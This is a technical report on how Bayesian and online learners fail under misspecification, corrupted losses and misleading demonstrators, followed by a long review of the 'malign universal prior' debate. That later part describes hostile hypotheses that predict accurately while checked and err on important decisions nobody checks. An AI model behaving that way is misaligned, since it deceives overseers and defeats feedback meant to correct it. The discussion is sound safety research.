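In this example, the posterior fails as a guide to the best classifier because the real error rate varies between inputs and the set of classifiers is rich enough to contain a lucky one at every stage. The failure cannot occur if the set is finite or if one of the forecasts is true. It also depends on how slowly the prior declines. With a prior that falls like 1/k², the argument fails when the best classifier errs 20 per cent of the time, but it still works when the best classifier errs 1 per cent of the time, and the learner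 can then err about 2 per cent of the time. Grünwald and Langford concede that statisticians have mostly applied this conversion to models with numerical outputs, which their proof does not cover.

### Curves that fail in different places

The same problem appears in a more ordinary task, fitting a curve to noisy points. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, toss a fair coin for each point. On heads, they draw x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise around zero. On tails, they put the point exactly at (0, 0). The hypotheses are polynomials of degree up to 50, and all of them assume the noise has the same size everywhere.

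The flat line y = 0 is the best hypothesis by every measure considered, and it has substantial prior weight. Yet with 100 data points, the posterior's average curve bends to follow the noise, and as the data grow, the posterior shifts to increasingly complex models. Standard Bayes works very well when the simulation leaves out the points at the origin, even though those points lie exactly on the flat line and ought to make the problem easier. The failure is essentially the same when independent random inputs replace the powers of x.

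The mixture again does well on log loss because its curves make different predictions. Complicated curves can all pass close to the origin and spread out elsewhere, so their averaged forecast is narrow at the origin and wide away from it. This resembles the real noise better than any single curve with constant noise can. The mixture therefore has a substantially lower log loss than the best hypothesis in the set, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. They say standard Bayes is fine for anyone who only wants a low log loss, but the squared error of the average curve is still poor.

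Their repair is to use a learning rate η below one in Bayes' rule:

new weight ∝ prior weight × P(data | hypothesis)^η

At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes, and at η = 0 the learner keeps its prior whatever the data. For the fair coin with hypotheses of 0.9 and 0.1, seeing two more heads than tails makes the first hypothesis 5.8 times as credible as the second at η = 0.4, compared with 81 times at η = 1. The learner then expects heads with probability 0.78 instead of 0.89.

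Lowering the learning rate η below 1 weakens the log-loss guarantee, because the upper bound on the mixture's regret rises from ln(1/prior weight) to ln(1/prior weight)/η. For 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses and η = 0.4, the bound rises from 6.9 to 17.3 nats. It still doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

The right value of η depends on the unknown process, so the learner has to estimate it. Choosing the η with the lowest mixture log loss doesn't work, because the mixture's log loss is the very score that hides the problem, and this method picks a value close to one. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm changes the score:

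1. It takes a list of candidate rates, such as 1, ½ and ¼.
2. For each rate it goes through the data in order, computing the posterior before each point.
3. It records the expected log loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior.
4. It chooses the rate with the lowest total.

This score penalizes disagreement among the hypotheses. If the two coin hypotheses have equal weight, the mixture loses 1 bit per toss of a fair coin, while a hypothesis drawn at random loses 1.74 bits on average. The two scores are nearly equal when the posterior is concentrated on hypotheses that agree, so SafeBayes picks a learning rate far below one only when the posterior is still spread over hypotheses that disagree.

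In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. Across the main experiments, its squared error was much lower than that of standard Bayes when the model was wrong, and hardly worse when the model was right. Several standard methods of model selection, including cross-validation, also did badly on these data. But the evidence comes from simulations that the researchers designed to show standard Bayes failing, and they say further study is needed to find out whether this happens with real data.

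A fixed lower learning rate would help the coin learner only for a while. After 10,000 tosses a lead of 100 in either direction is typical, and even at η = 0.4 that gives one hypothesis practically all the weight. Slower learning helps when the set contains a good hypothesis. If every hypothesis is bad, the learner needs a larger set, or hypotheses that are themselves sets of distributions.

### The cost of committing to one model

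Many practical learners must predict with a single setting of their parameters, as a fitted logistic regression does. *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (Marsden, Duchi and Valiant, 2021) measures how much worse this restriction makes predictions when the model is slightly wrong. The distance γ between the true process and the nearest model in the class is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, so γ = 0.01 means that none of the nearest model's probabilities is off by more than one percentage point.

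For a broad range of problems, a learner that must predict with a model from a given class can have regret of order √(γn) relative to the best model in that class after n examples. A learner that averages the models has regret of order d log n for any true process, where d is the number of parameters. Going from 10,000 examples to a million multiplies √(γn) by 10 and d log n by only 1.5.

They explain this by the shape of the loss. A logistic model that gives an outcome a probability of 0.999 gains almost nothing by moving to 0.9999, but it loses a great deal if the outcome doesn't occur. Where the loss is this flat on one side, ordinary data barely narrow down the right parameter, and a small γ lets an adversary add a few surprising outcomes that cause large losses. When the input and coefficient vectors are long, the slow rate for logistic regression persists until the number of examples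 is exponentially large in the product of their lengths. An average of models is safer because it always includes some that are less confident.

An average can express forecasts that no single model can, which could make it unfair to compare averaging with a committed learner. In one example from Marsden and colleagues, the best single model is useless while a mixture of two has no loss. But they also prove that, under regularity conditions, the aggregated forecast converges to the best single model in the class. Its advantage over a committed learner therefore comes mostly from being cautious while the data are inconclusive.

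This convergence fails in the two earlier examples. When the number of parameters is fixed and modest and the loss is well behaved, the posterior converges on the best available model even though none is true, and only the learner that commits too early loses its guarantee. But the posterior itself may never converge if the number of hypotheses is unlimited.

### Which learners survive in a market

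Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, put Bayesian and regret-minimizing investors in the same market. In each round one of several states occurs, with fixed probabilities, and each asset pays out in only one state. Investors divide their wealth among the assets. The price of an asset is the average share of wealth that investors put into it, weighted by how rich they are. When a state occurs, each investor's share of total wealth is multiplied by

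the fraction invested in that state / its price

Wealth shares update by Bayes' rule, acting as the posterior weights, and prices are the mixture prediction. A Bayesian investor puts a share of its wealth into each asset equal to the probability it gives the corresponding state, so its log wealth equals its negative total log loss, up to a constant. The difference in regret between two investors is therefore the logarithm of their wealth ratio, up to a constant set by their starting wealth. An investor survives only if its regret stays no more than a fixed amount above any rival's.

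This is far stricter than the usual goal, which is for average regret to shrink to zero. The table shows what happens to different investors when one rival is a Bayesian whose finite list of models includes the true probabilities.

| Investor | Growth of regret over T rounds | Fate against that rival |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true probabilities | constant | survives |
| Bayesian, finite list that includes the truth | constant | survives |
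| Bayesian, continuous range of models | log T | vanishes |
| Regret minimizer | log T or √T | vanishes |
| Bayesian, finite list that omits the truth | proportional to T | vanishes |

With two states, a good regret minimizer can keep its regret to about ½ ln T. Its wealth relative to the Bayesian then falls like 1/√T, to about 1 per cent after 10,000 rounds and 0.1 per cent after a million. Its regret bound still holds but is too loose to prevent this. The third row shows that a Bayesian with a prior spread over a continuous range also learns too slowly. The winner does better because it has the exact answer on a short list. If two Bayesians both have the truth on their lists, with prior weights of one third and one quarter, neither disappears, and they end up with about 57 and 43 per cent of the wealth.

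The same Bayesian fails if its list of models is slightly wrong. In one simulation the true probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, and the closest model on the Bayesian's list was 0.8 and 0.2. That error reduces its log wealth by 0.028 nats per round relative to an investor who knows the truth, which amounts to a trillionfold loss in 1,000 rounds. In the simulation it competed instead with a regret minimizer, which needed time to find the best of three models. The Bayesian therefore held at least half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 rounds, but the regret minimizer held almost all of it in the second half of the million-round run. The regret minimizer's list included the true probabilities, so this run shows the effect of a missing model more than a difference between the two methods.

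How long a nearly correct Bayesian can expect to hold more than half the wealth depends on its rival's regret. Easley and colleagues' formula implies that a Bayesian who believes 0.71 where the truth is 0.70 can expect to do so for at most about 5,000 rounds if the rival's regret stays one nat above that of someone who knows the odds. The limit rises to about 55,000 rounds, already longer than a career of trading once a day, if the rival's regret is ln T, and to 25 million if it is √T.

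Errors in updating can also increase regret. Easley and colleagues study a Bayesian learner that has the right model but in each round randomly gives the new data slightly too much weight and its old beliefs slightly too little, or the reverse. The errors average zero, but their effects multiply across rounds, so with errors of 10 per cent, evidence from 1,000 rounds ago typically keeps less than 1 per cent of its influence. The learner's beliefs never settle, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

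The first of two proposed compromises deals with probabilities that change. Suppose a Bayesian has two models, one giving an event probability 0.7 and the other 0.3, and the first is true for 5,000 rounds. The second model then trails by about 1,700 nats, so if it becomes the true one, the learner needs about another 5,000 rounds to favor it. The modified rule adds 1/t² to every weight after round t and rescales. After 5,000 rounds no model can trail by more than about 17 nats, and the learner recovers in about 50 rounds. The additions shrink fast enough that regret stays constant with high probability if nothing changes. The rule works only if all the true models are among the learner's models.

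The second compromise handles a list of hypotheses that omits the truth. The learner invests as a Bayesian while simulating a regret minimizer, and it switches permanently to the regret minimizer if the Bayesian falls too far behind. The threshold must be high enough that bad luck rarely triggers a switch when the truth is on the list, so that the learner keeps its constant expected regret in that case. If the truth is missing, the learner's regret is at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

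But the protection is slow to act. For the Bayesian that believed 0.8 instead of 0.7, with three equally weighted models and a horizon of a million rounds, the threshold in the theorem would trigger a switch only after about 560,000 rounds. By then the learner would trail a good rival by about 15,800 nats, and its relative wealth would be practically zero. The compromise keeps average regret low but doesn't ensure that the learner survives in the market that motivated it.

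### A demonstrator that misleads

In the cases so far, the hypotheses were wrong but the data were accurate. A learner can also misunderstand where its data come from. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown payoffs. It uses Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis from its posterior in each round and taking the best action under that hypothesis. It also sees the payoffs of another agent, which it assumes always takes the best action. This report calls that agent a "demonstrator" instead of the paper's term, "expert", to avoid confusion with the experts of online learning.

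In simulations with 500 hypotheses and 50 actions, learners that first saw 2,000 payoffs from an honest demonstrator had almost no regret from the start. A mistaken demonstrator sometimes took a random inferior action. At worst, its payoffs didn't help, and if it was right often enough, the learner still found the best action, but more slowly. An adversarial demonstrator sometimes showed payoffs from a different world, chosen so that its best action was the worst one in the real world. When it did this often, the learner's regret rose above that of a learner with no information.

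The posterior converges on whichever hypothesis best matches the demonstrator's overall mix of payoffs. Suppose the best action succeeds 90 per cent of the time in the real world and 60 per cent of the time in the false one. If fewer than about 42 per cent of the payoffs come from the false world, the learner converges on the truth. Above that share, the learner becomes "confidently wrong", in the paper's phrase. If half the payoffs are false, the odds for the false world are typically about e^212 to 1 after 5,000 payoffs in total, and more data from the same source increase them further.

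The regret bound for Thompson sampling doesn't help here. It has the form

expected regret ≤ C√(T × (H − I))

where C is a constant, H is the learner's initial uncertainty about which action is best, and I is the amount by which the demonstrator's data are expected to reduce it. The expectation is an average over the learner's prior and assumes an honest demonstrator. A misled learner may have almost no uncertainty left, which would normally suggest low regret. So both the posterior and the bound built on it fail, and for the same reason: the learner had no hypothesis in which the demonstrator was unreliable.

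Jarne Ornia and colleagues address this by adding such hypotheses. Their learner keeps a joint belief about the world and about how often the demonstrator takes each action. It then learns from the demonstrator or from its own experience, whichever it expects to be more informative. They tested this with a demonstrator that took the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. The learner came to rely on its own experience, while the regret of a learner that trusted the demonstrator stayed high. But the method assumes that the demonstrator follows a fixed policy and can show only real payoffs from the real world. The adversarial demonstrator violated the second assumption, and the trust experiment did not include that demonstrator.

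### Falsified losses

Hedge's guarantee holds wherever the losses come from, provided the learner sees them correctly. *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts* (Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. In each round an adversary sets the true losses of K experts and shows the learner a falsified version. The falsifications for each expert add up to at most C over the whole game. One expert's true loss is always zero, and the learner's score is its total true loss.

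No algorithm can guarantee less than order C log K. An example with 1,024 experts and C = 100 shows why. For 100 rounds, the adversary gives a random half of the experts a true loss of 1 but reports 0 for everyone. The learner cannot tell the halves apart, so its expected loss is about 50. The adversary then gives the bad half a loss of 1 in every later round, reports it honestly, and repeats the process on the remaining half. After ten stages, one good expert is left and the learner has lost about 500. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the adversary has falsified each expert's loss in at most 1 per cent of rounds, but the learner has lost in about 5 per cent.

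Hedge with a constant learning rate can do much worse, with a true loss of order C²/log K or more. At a rate of 1 with 1,000 experts, an expert whose reported loss is about 7 below every other expert's outweighs all of them combined. The adversary can line up about 14 experts whose reported losses are roughly 7 apart, all below 100. The learner follows each in turn while that expert incurs 100 true losses that the adversary reports as zero. The adversary then reports the expert's losses honestly, and it falls behind. The learner loses about 1,400 in total. The best expert cannot displace these experts sooner because the adversary has reported 100 losses for it that never happened. Hedge's bound on the reported losses holds throughout.

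A lower learning rate prevents this kind of capture. At η = 1/C, a difference of 100 in reported loss changes the relative weight of two experts by a factor of only 2.7, so falsified scores don't let any expert dominate. Sima and colleagues prove that the true loss is then of order C log K, which matches the lower bound. However, the learner has to know C to set this rate.

Adjusting the rate during the game based on the reported losses does not fully solve this. For any such rule and any β between 1 and 3/2, there are values of C and K for which the true loss is at least of order C^β. The learner does better by guessing a value of C, running Hedge at the matching rate, and doubling the guess and restarting whenever it proves too low. This comes within a factor of log T of the best possible result without knowing C. If the best expert has a nonzero true loss L*, the regret is of order √(C(C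 + L*) ln K) + C log K when C and L* are known.

These guarantees are only useful if C is small compared with T, the length of the game. If the adversary can falsify a fixed share of every expert's losses indefinitely, the bound grows in proportion to T and average regret need not shrink. A Bayesian learner that treats the same reports as accurate is equally vulnerable, and its posterior does not reveal the corruption. Each of the 14 experts has most of the weight and an apparently perfect recent record while it is in the lead.

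## The argument that hostile hypotheses dominate the universal prior

Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that hostile hypotheses could capture a learner even if its data are accurate and every computable hypothesis has some prior weight. He reasoned that some of the shortest programs that reproduce the data may simulate other universes, whose inhabitants may want to influence the learner. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an online index of the debate, lists ten later posts from 2018 to 2025. Opinion is still divided. The blogger nostalgebraist wrote in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) that the argument "never made sense to me". The AI alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy said in Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the argument sounds absurd at first but grows more convincing with thought.

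Programs that fit the data equally well keep the ratio of their prior weights, so hostile programs dominate if they are shorter, or more numerous, than the honest programs that fit. Hostile programs can dominate even if they are long. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu guesses that the data surrounding an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, in which case every program that fits, honest or hostile, would be at least a megabyte long.

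### The premises

Christiano's example is a learner that predicts the readings of a camera. One program that fits the readings simulates our universe from its beginning, finds the camera and outputs its readings. This program can be shorter than one that simulates only the Earth, and its longer running time does not reduce its weight in the universal prior. In a 2022 attempt to estimate these lengths, Charlie Steiner put the number of electrons on Earth at about 10^51, so a direct description of their state would take roughly that many bits. The laws and starting conditions of the whole universe might take a few hundred bits.

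Another program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and report what the camera sees. Xu explains how this indirect program could be shorter than a direct one by imagining a version of the Python programming language in which every letter outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and call the command that runs quoted text.

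The argument has four premises.

1. Some very short programs produce universes in which reasoners evolve. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Xu guesses that the rules, a suitable starting pattern and an instruction for reading one cell would take about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.
2. Some of these reasoners want to influence other universes. They discover that their own physics is simple, infer that their universe has a large weight in the universal prior, and realise that someone might use that prior to make decisions.
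3. They can control what the program prints. It might print the state of one cell at regular intervals, for instance, so they work out which places in their universe are easiest to describe and write their forecasts there.
4. They can match the learner's data. With unlimited running time, they can simulate vast numbers of civilisations, find those that use the prior and copy what the learner sees.

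One objection is that adding a later switch to errors makes a correct prediction program longer. Xu replies that the program contains no switch because it specifies only a universe and a place in it to read, and the plan to err comes from inhabitants who evolved there. John Wentworth objects that enough data must eventually remove such hypotheses, but this concerns how long they keep their weight, not how much they start with.

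### Counting the bits

Each program must specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions and a pointer that finds the data within the simulated universe. The pointer for the true hypothesis must single out one camera among all the places in the universe. It also needs what Kosoy calls bridge rules, which translate the quantities in the laws of physics into the learner's observations. Physicists can write down an elegant theory of quantum fields, but translating fields into camera pixels is extremely complicated. The inhabitants of a rival universe can avoid most of this complexity by writing their forecasts in something simple, such as the spins of particular electrons.

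The rival hypothesis also needs extra bits. If only one civilisation in 1,000 tries to influence the prior, that adds about 10 bits, the number needed to specify an event with a probability of 1/1,000. Specifying that the inhabitants choose this camera, out of everything they might want to predict, adds more. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Component | True hypothesis | Rival, targets chosen broadly | Rival, targets chosen narrowly |
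|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 500 bits | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Starting conditions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pointer to the data or output | 300 | 40 | 40 |
| Decision to influence the prior | none | 10 | 10 |
| Choice of this camera | none | 240 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 890 | 850 |

If the inhabitants choose their targets broadly, the rival is 10 bits shorter than the true hypothesis. It therefore has 1,024 times the weight, or 99.9 per cent of the two hypotheses' combined weight. If they choose more narrowly, the gap is 50 bits and the odds are about 10^15 to one in the rival's favour. Kosoy suggests that simpler bridge rules might save 100 bits, which would make the odds about 10^30 to one. But if the choice of camera took 300 bits, the rival would be 50 bits longer than the true hypothesis, and the odds would be about 10^15 to one in favour of the true hypothesis.

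The 40-bit saving in the last column corresponds to what Christiano calls the anthropic update. The inhabitants want to influence only learners that use a version of the prior in which the inhabitants' own universe has a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a version, so ignoring the rest saves 20 to 30 bits. Ignoring unimportant decisions saves another 10 if one decision in 1,000 matters. An honest program that simulates our universe gets no such saving, because its pointer must specify the camera whether or not anyone uses the readings.

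A short honest program could in principle make the same anthropic update by sampling from the universal prior, conditioned on someone using the result for an important decision. Christiano replies that describing the prior within one of its own programs takes more bits than describing a simple universe. One critic answers that reasoners who evolve in such a universe face the same overhead when they work out what the prior contains. Neither side has produced a program whose length can be measured. Even before the anthropic update, Christiano thinks it plausible that the rivals hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior weight, which he considers absurdly high. An honest program with a 300-bit pointer would have far less.

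The choice of universal computer adds uncertainty. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that changing this computer changes the length of any shortest description by at most a constant. But the constant can be larger than 50 bits, so the table could favour the rival on one computer and the true hypothesis on another. Xu suggests randomising the choice using precise historical data that would take a lot of computation to simulate, so that the inhabitants could not tell which version to target. This would remove much of the anthropic update, unless some civilisations could run the simulation anyway or coordinate to cover all the versions.

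### Whether the inhabitants can control the output

The third premise holds only if the inhabitants can work out where the program reads its output. But the instructions that run a simulated universe are separate from those that print, and the inhabitants can't learn the printing rule from anything inside their universe. For every program that prints 1 in some situation, an equally short one prints 0 instead. The critic who raised this problem considers a simple machine with 80 printing instructions, each of which can print 0, print 1 or do nothing. The inhabitants' chance of guessing all 80 is one in 3^80, a penalty of about 127 bits.

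Christiano replies that the true hypothesis has a similar problem. The people who built the camera did not know how the program for their universe prints either, so only a tiny fraction of possible printing rules happen to print the camera's readings. Inhabitants trying to control the output can prepare for many plausible rules at once. If they covered 1,000 times as many rules as the camera does by accident, they would gain 10 bits. He thinks their real advantage is much larger.

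The critic answers that the inhabitants would have no good reason to do any of this. They never learn whether their efforts worked, so each step requires them to act on a wild guess. Christiano allows for this by assuming that they try with low probability, which reduces a civilisation's weight by only a few bits. If it tries 1 per cent of the time, for instance, the reduction is less than 7 bits. The two disagree about whether many such small reductions add up to more bits than the pointer saves.

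### Attempts to repair the prior

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor (2017) goes through a series of fixes. Her example is a learner that must predict what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year.

The first fix is to let the learner make the anthropic update itself. In this approach, which Taylor calls naturalised induction, the learner reasons as a computer in the physical world that receives a certain sequence of data. However, aliens in the learner's universe could guess the sequence, build many computers that receive it, and then send those computers a message of their choice. If they built 999 computers for every real one, a learner that gave each computer equal weight would assign a probability of 99.9 per cent to receiving the aliens' message next.

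Ignoring simulated people would not help if the aliens used real planets. Taylor imagines "zoos", Earth-like planets where hidden nanobots influence what the person in the room writes.

A further fix is importance weighting, which gives more weight to computers whose predictions affect more of the universe. A computer on the real Earth might influence the future of a galaxy, while one in a zoo would influence almost nothing. But the designer would need to know which parts of the universe are important before the learner had learned anything about the universe. If the measure of importance overvalued some barren region, the aliens could give their zoos access to that region and regain the weight those zoos had lost. Taylor and Christiano were pessimistic about getting the measure right.

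The last proposal is to penalise computation. The speed prior adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program that runs for 10^60 steps counts as about 200 bits longer. This should penalise programs that run until intelligent life evolves, but it would also penalise a program that simulates our own universe. Taylor doubts that it would work, because a hostile program need not simulate aliens in detail. It could reason abstractly about how likely the Earth is to be in a zoo, which might take little code and little time. A commenter asked how such a program could know what the aliens would write without simulating them, and the post does not settle the question.

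Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a more formal approach related to the first fix. The learner's hypotheses describe the universe from the outside, without reference to the learner's sensors. The learner then searches each hypothetical universe for places where its own source code is running, and expects to observe the inputs to that code. The true hypothesis no longer needs a long description of one camera, so the rival loses its advantage, which Kosoy estimates at perhaps 100 bits.

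Kosoy illustrates the problem with sensor-centred hypotheses with the example of a towel thrown over a camera. A learner might suppose that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black. A physicist would dismiss this because nothing about one camera could affect the laws of nature. But "all pixels are black" is a very simple condition for a learner whose hypotheses are about pixels, so this theory's description is only slightly longer than that of ordinary physics.

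In the 2022 interview, Kosoy conjectured, but had not proved, that physicalist learners in the same universe would come to agree, which would prevent one of them from concluding that it alone is in a simulation. Kosoy also thought that some ordinary learners might discover physicalism, as one hypothesis among many, if they can run short versions of their own code. Removing bridge rules eliminates the rival's saving on the pointer, but it does not by itself deal with Taylor's aliens, because a search for the learner's source code would also find the aliens' copies. The theory would also need to weigh copies by a rule that the aliens cannot exploit.

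### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth at first thought that the argument described good reasoning rather than an attack. If the universal prior gave a high probability to being in a simulation, people should take that possibility seriously too. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, partly withdraws this view. Anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of our universe, but the universal prior does not include this information. It gives data from a robot's camera no higher probability than data from a dust cloud or the inside of a star. The true hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify a fact that people take for granted, and a rival hypothesis can explain the same fact in fewer bits.

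Wyeth calls the learner's universe Predictoria and the attackers' universe Adversaria. The argument depends on whether a description of Adversaria's physics is longer than a pointer to the learner's planet. The attackers care only about decision-makers, so their hypothesis can leave out most of that pointer.

Wei Dai, whose comment Wyeth quotes, gives a version in which the two lengths are nearly equal. Both universes have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. Adversaria's civilisation has spread through its universe and built a trillion physical copies of Predictoria, with hidden machines that can intervene at important moments. A pointer to any one copy is about as long as a pointer to the original, so each copy has about the same weight. Together the copies have a trillion times the original's weight, an advantage of 40 bits. The program needs no extra code for Adversaria's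 technology or plans, which develop from the universe's starting conditions. If only one civilisation in 1,000 becomes like Adversaria, the combined advantage is still a factor of a billion. But the advantage depends on all trillion copies being of this particular planet, and it would disappear if Adversaria built one copy each of a trillion different planets.

Wyeth adds that the rival hypothesis must specify when Adversaria will intervene. Each important moment that passes without an intervention counts against it. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so such moments become rarer over time, and the learner should eventually conclude that nobody will intervene. This could take many years. Wei Dai suggests that Adversaria could avoid losing probability this way by abandoning copies in which it has already intervened and starting new ones from Predictoria's latest state.

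Wyeth then lists what the attack requires of Adversaria:

- Its laws and starting conditions have a short description.
- Intelligent life evolves there without the program having to specify it.
- This happens fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time could be long.
- The inhabitants care a great deal about influencing other universes.
- They have enough computing power for many simulations.
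- They can coordinate with other civilisations attempting the same thing, though none of them can compute the universal prior.

Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, because otherwise Adversaria would have to run far more simulations to include it. The learner must also be able to reason about Adversaria.

If each of the six conditions on Adversaria had an independent one-in-ten chance of holding, the penalty for requiring all six would be about 20 bits. A rival with a 100-bit advantage would still be far ahead, but one with a 10-bit advantage would fall behind. If any condition were impossible, no advantage would be large enough. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

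Competition between attackers might also weaken their motive, because their efforts could cancel out. Xu replies that prior weight falls so steeply with program length that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. Even 100 equally strong civilisations could agree that each will attempt the attack with a probability of 1 per cent, for a penalty of less than 7 bits.

### A version without program lengths

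David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that most of this bit counting is a distraction. He imagines an honest, superintelligent oracle that people consult about whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or accept its demands. The oracle reasons that such decisions are rare in reality but can be simulated with few resources. If there are a million simulations for every real case, and the oracle gives every case, real or simulated, equal weight, it concludes that its own case has a one-in-a-million chance of being real, which is equivalent to a 20-bit advantage for the simulation hypothesis.

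In this version, simulators gain weight by running many copies, whereas in Christiano's they may need only one if it is in an easily described part of a simple universe. Matolcsi argues that the simulators could therefore live in universes like ours, so it doesn't matter whether life can evolve in very short programs or whether the beings that evolve there can control easily described places. An infinite universe still requires some way to weight its infinitely many copies, and the universal prior is one candidate.

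The simpler argument avoids two doubtful premises but adds the assumption that every copy counts equally. Wyeth accepted it as a correct generalisation but said that nobody has turned the original into rigorous mathematics. Neither version, then, is based on reliable calculations.

Matolcsi also points out that the weight depends on who assigns it. The simulation that needs the least compute would contain only the oracle and its inputs. A farmer whose land the decision would give away has good reason to doubt being in one, because the simulators would not need to include a farmer. The oracle can therefore be nearly certain of something that the people relying on it should find unlikely.

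Matolcsi proposes weighting each possibility by how much depends on the decision, since real decisions usually affect far more than simulated ones. That could make the real case decisive despite its low probability, but it would not change the probability of the hostile hypotheses.

### A prior that nobody can run

Steiner set out to show that rival hypotheses have little weight, but ended up accepting that they could dominate and concluding that this matters little. In Steiner's estimate, whether they dominate depends on how rarely people use the universal prior. The true hypothesis has to single out one person from everyone similar in the universe. The rival has to single out our universe, which takes perhaps a few hundred bits, and then one person from those who use the prior. If only one person ever uses it, the second step takes almost no bits. If everyone uses it many times, singling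 out the person takes as many bits as it does for the true hypothesis, so the rival is longer overall. The first person to use the prior for a momentous decision would still be easy to single out, even if many others used it later.

Steiner thinks this matters little because nobody can run the universal prior, although computable approximations exist, as Neth notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022). The attackers also have less motive, since they gain nothing by influencing a prior that nobody uses.

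Uncomputability also creates a difficulty within the argument, because an ordinary program cannot simulate someone who is really using the universal prior. In Steiner's workaround, the attackers simulate that person's world only up to the moment of use, then write down the data and the forecast they want. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, instead enlarges the set of hypotheses to include programs that can consult an idealised device about other programs that also consult it. The device answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Kusum proves that one predictor in this class has a regret bound relative to every hypothesis computable from the predictor's own forecasts. A hypothesis in this class can therefore describe a world that contains the predictor. One would still need to compare the lengths of the true and hostile hypotheses.

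Kosoy rejects Steiner's conclusion that the problem is only a curiosity. In a review posted beneath Xu's essay, Kosoy lists three ingredients of the problem: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses about the learner's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out which civilisations would run simulations. Any powerful learner needs the first, and a practical one could have all three without using a universal prior. Steiner doubts that abstract reasoning would be enough, because predicting what the inhabitants of another universe would write is hard without simulating them.

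A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested studying a learner that someone could, in principle, run. It would give equal prior weight to every program below a certain length, excluding any that take too long. Another commenter replied that this would exclude an exact simulation of our universe, which takes an enormous amount of computation. The learner would instead have to rely on approximations, or on programs that are themselves general learning methods. The weight of hostile hypotheses would then depend on how many of the short, fast learning methods have goals of their own, rather than on the lengths of Predictoria and Adversaria. No one in the debate has estimated that number.

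## Why a small total error leaves room for one chosen error

In a review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth objected that a regret bound seems to eliminate the influence of hostile hypotheses eventually, however much weight they start with. With enough data, Solomonoff's learner predicts at least as well as any program in every computable world. If the inhabitants of a simulated universe distort a prediction, they make it less accurate, and their program loses weight to one that predicts without the distortion. In the long run, they can keep their influence only by never using it. Wentworth concluded that a designer could remove the problem by giving the learner plenty of data before asking it for anything, although nobody can compute how much is enough.

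Christiano replied that the argument fails if some important decisions yield no feedback and hostile hypotheses can recognise those decisions. Such hypotheses can predict accurately when someone will check the outcome and err when nobody will. Suppose nobody ever learns the outcome of one round in every hundred. Over a million rounds, a hostile hypothesis can err in all 10,000 of these without losing any weight, because Bayes' rule changes weights only when an outcome is observed.

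Christiano agreed that the problem is unimportant if every important decision gets feedback and there is time to recover from a bad one. Wentworth agreed that feedback was close to the central issue, but thought catastrophes had little to do with it. He argued that if people can tell a right decision from a wrong one, they can put such cases in the training data and remove the hostile hypotheses in advance. Christiano answered that people must also know which cases to include. If they can't find a dangerous case beforehand, they will first meet it in use, as the operator of the chemical tank did when perfect feedback came only after the tank was open.

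### Ten bits out of a hundred

Lucius Bushnaq and Jeremy Gillen had a similar argument in 2025, in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. Bushnaq had proposed the learner that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. Gillen asked how anyone could know that these programs had no goals of their own, and Bushnaq pointed to the bounds on prediction error. He had sketched such a bound in *Proof idea* (2025), and *From SLT to AIT* (2025) gives a full version. As with the universal prior, the learner's expected regret relative to any program within those limits is at most that program's length in bits. The bound doesn't assume that future inputs resemble past ones.

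Gillen replied that hostile hypotheses are compatible with the bound. They predict very well on average, so their total error stays well below it, and the error that serves their purpose can come arbitrarily late. They can also make false predictions about options the learner is unlikely to choose, which nobody will ever check. Gillen offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of how error bounds could exclude such hypotheses.

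A calculation supports Gillen. Suppose that all hypotheses are deterministic, the true one has a prior weight of 2^−100, and a hostile one has 2^−90. The two agree for a million rounds, while the data eliminate all the others. The hostile hypothesis then has 1,024 times the weight of the true one. When it errs, the mixture gives the real outcome a probability of 1/1,025 and loses about 10 bits. The regret bound relative to the true hypothesis is 100 bits, so it allows this error.

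The bound limits how often this can happen. A deterministic truth has zero loss, so the mixture's regret equals its total loss, and the bound allows at most ten rounds in which the mixture loses about 10 bits. In this example there can be only one such round, because the learner has already lost about 90 bits while eliminating the other hypotheses.

The posterior gives the same figure, 10 bits. The learner's remaining loss relative to the truth is at most the negative logarithm of the truth's current weight. Rounds in which the two hypotheses agree don't change that weight, so even a million correct predictions in such rounds leave the bound at 10 bits. The learner can't determine this bound because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

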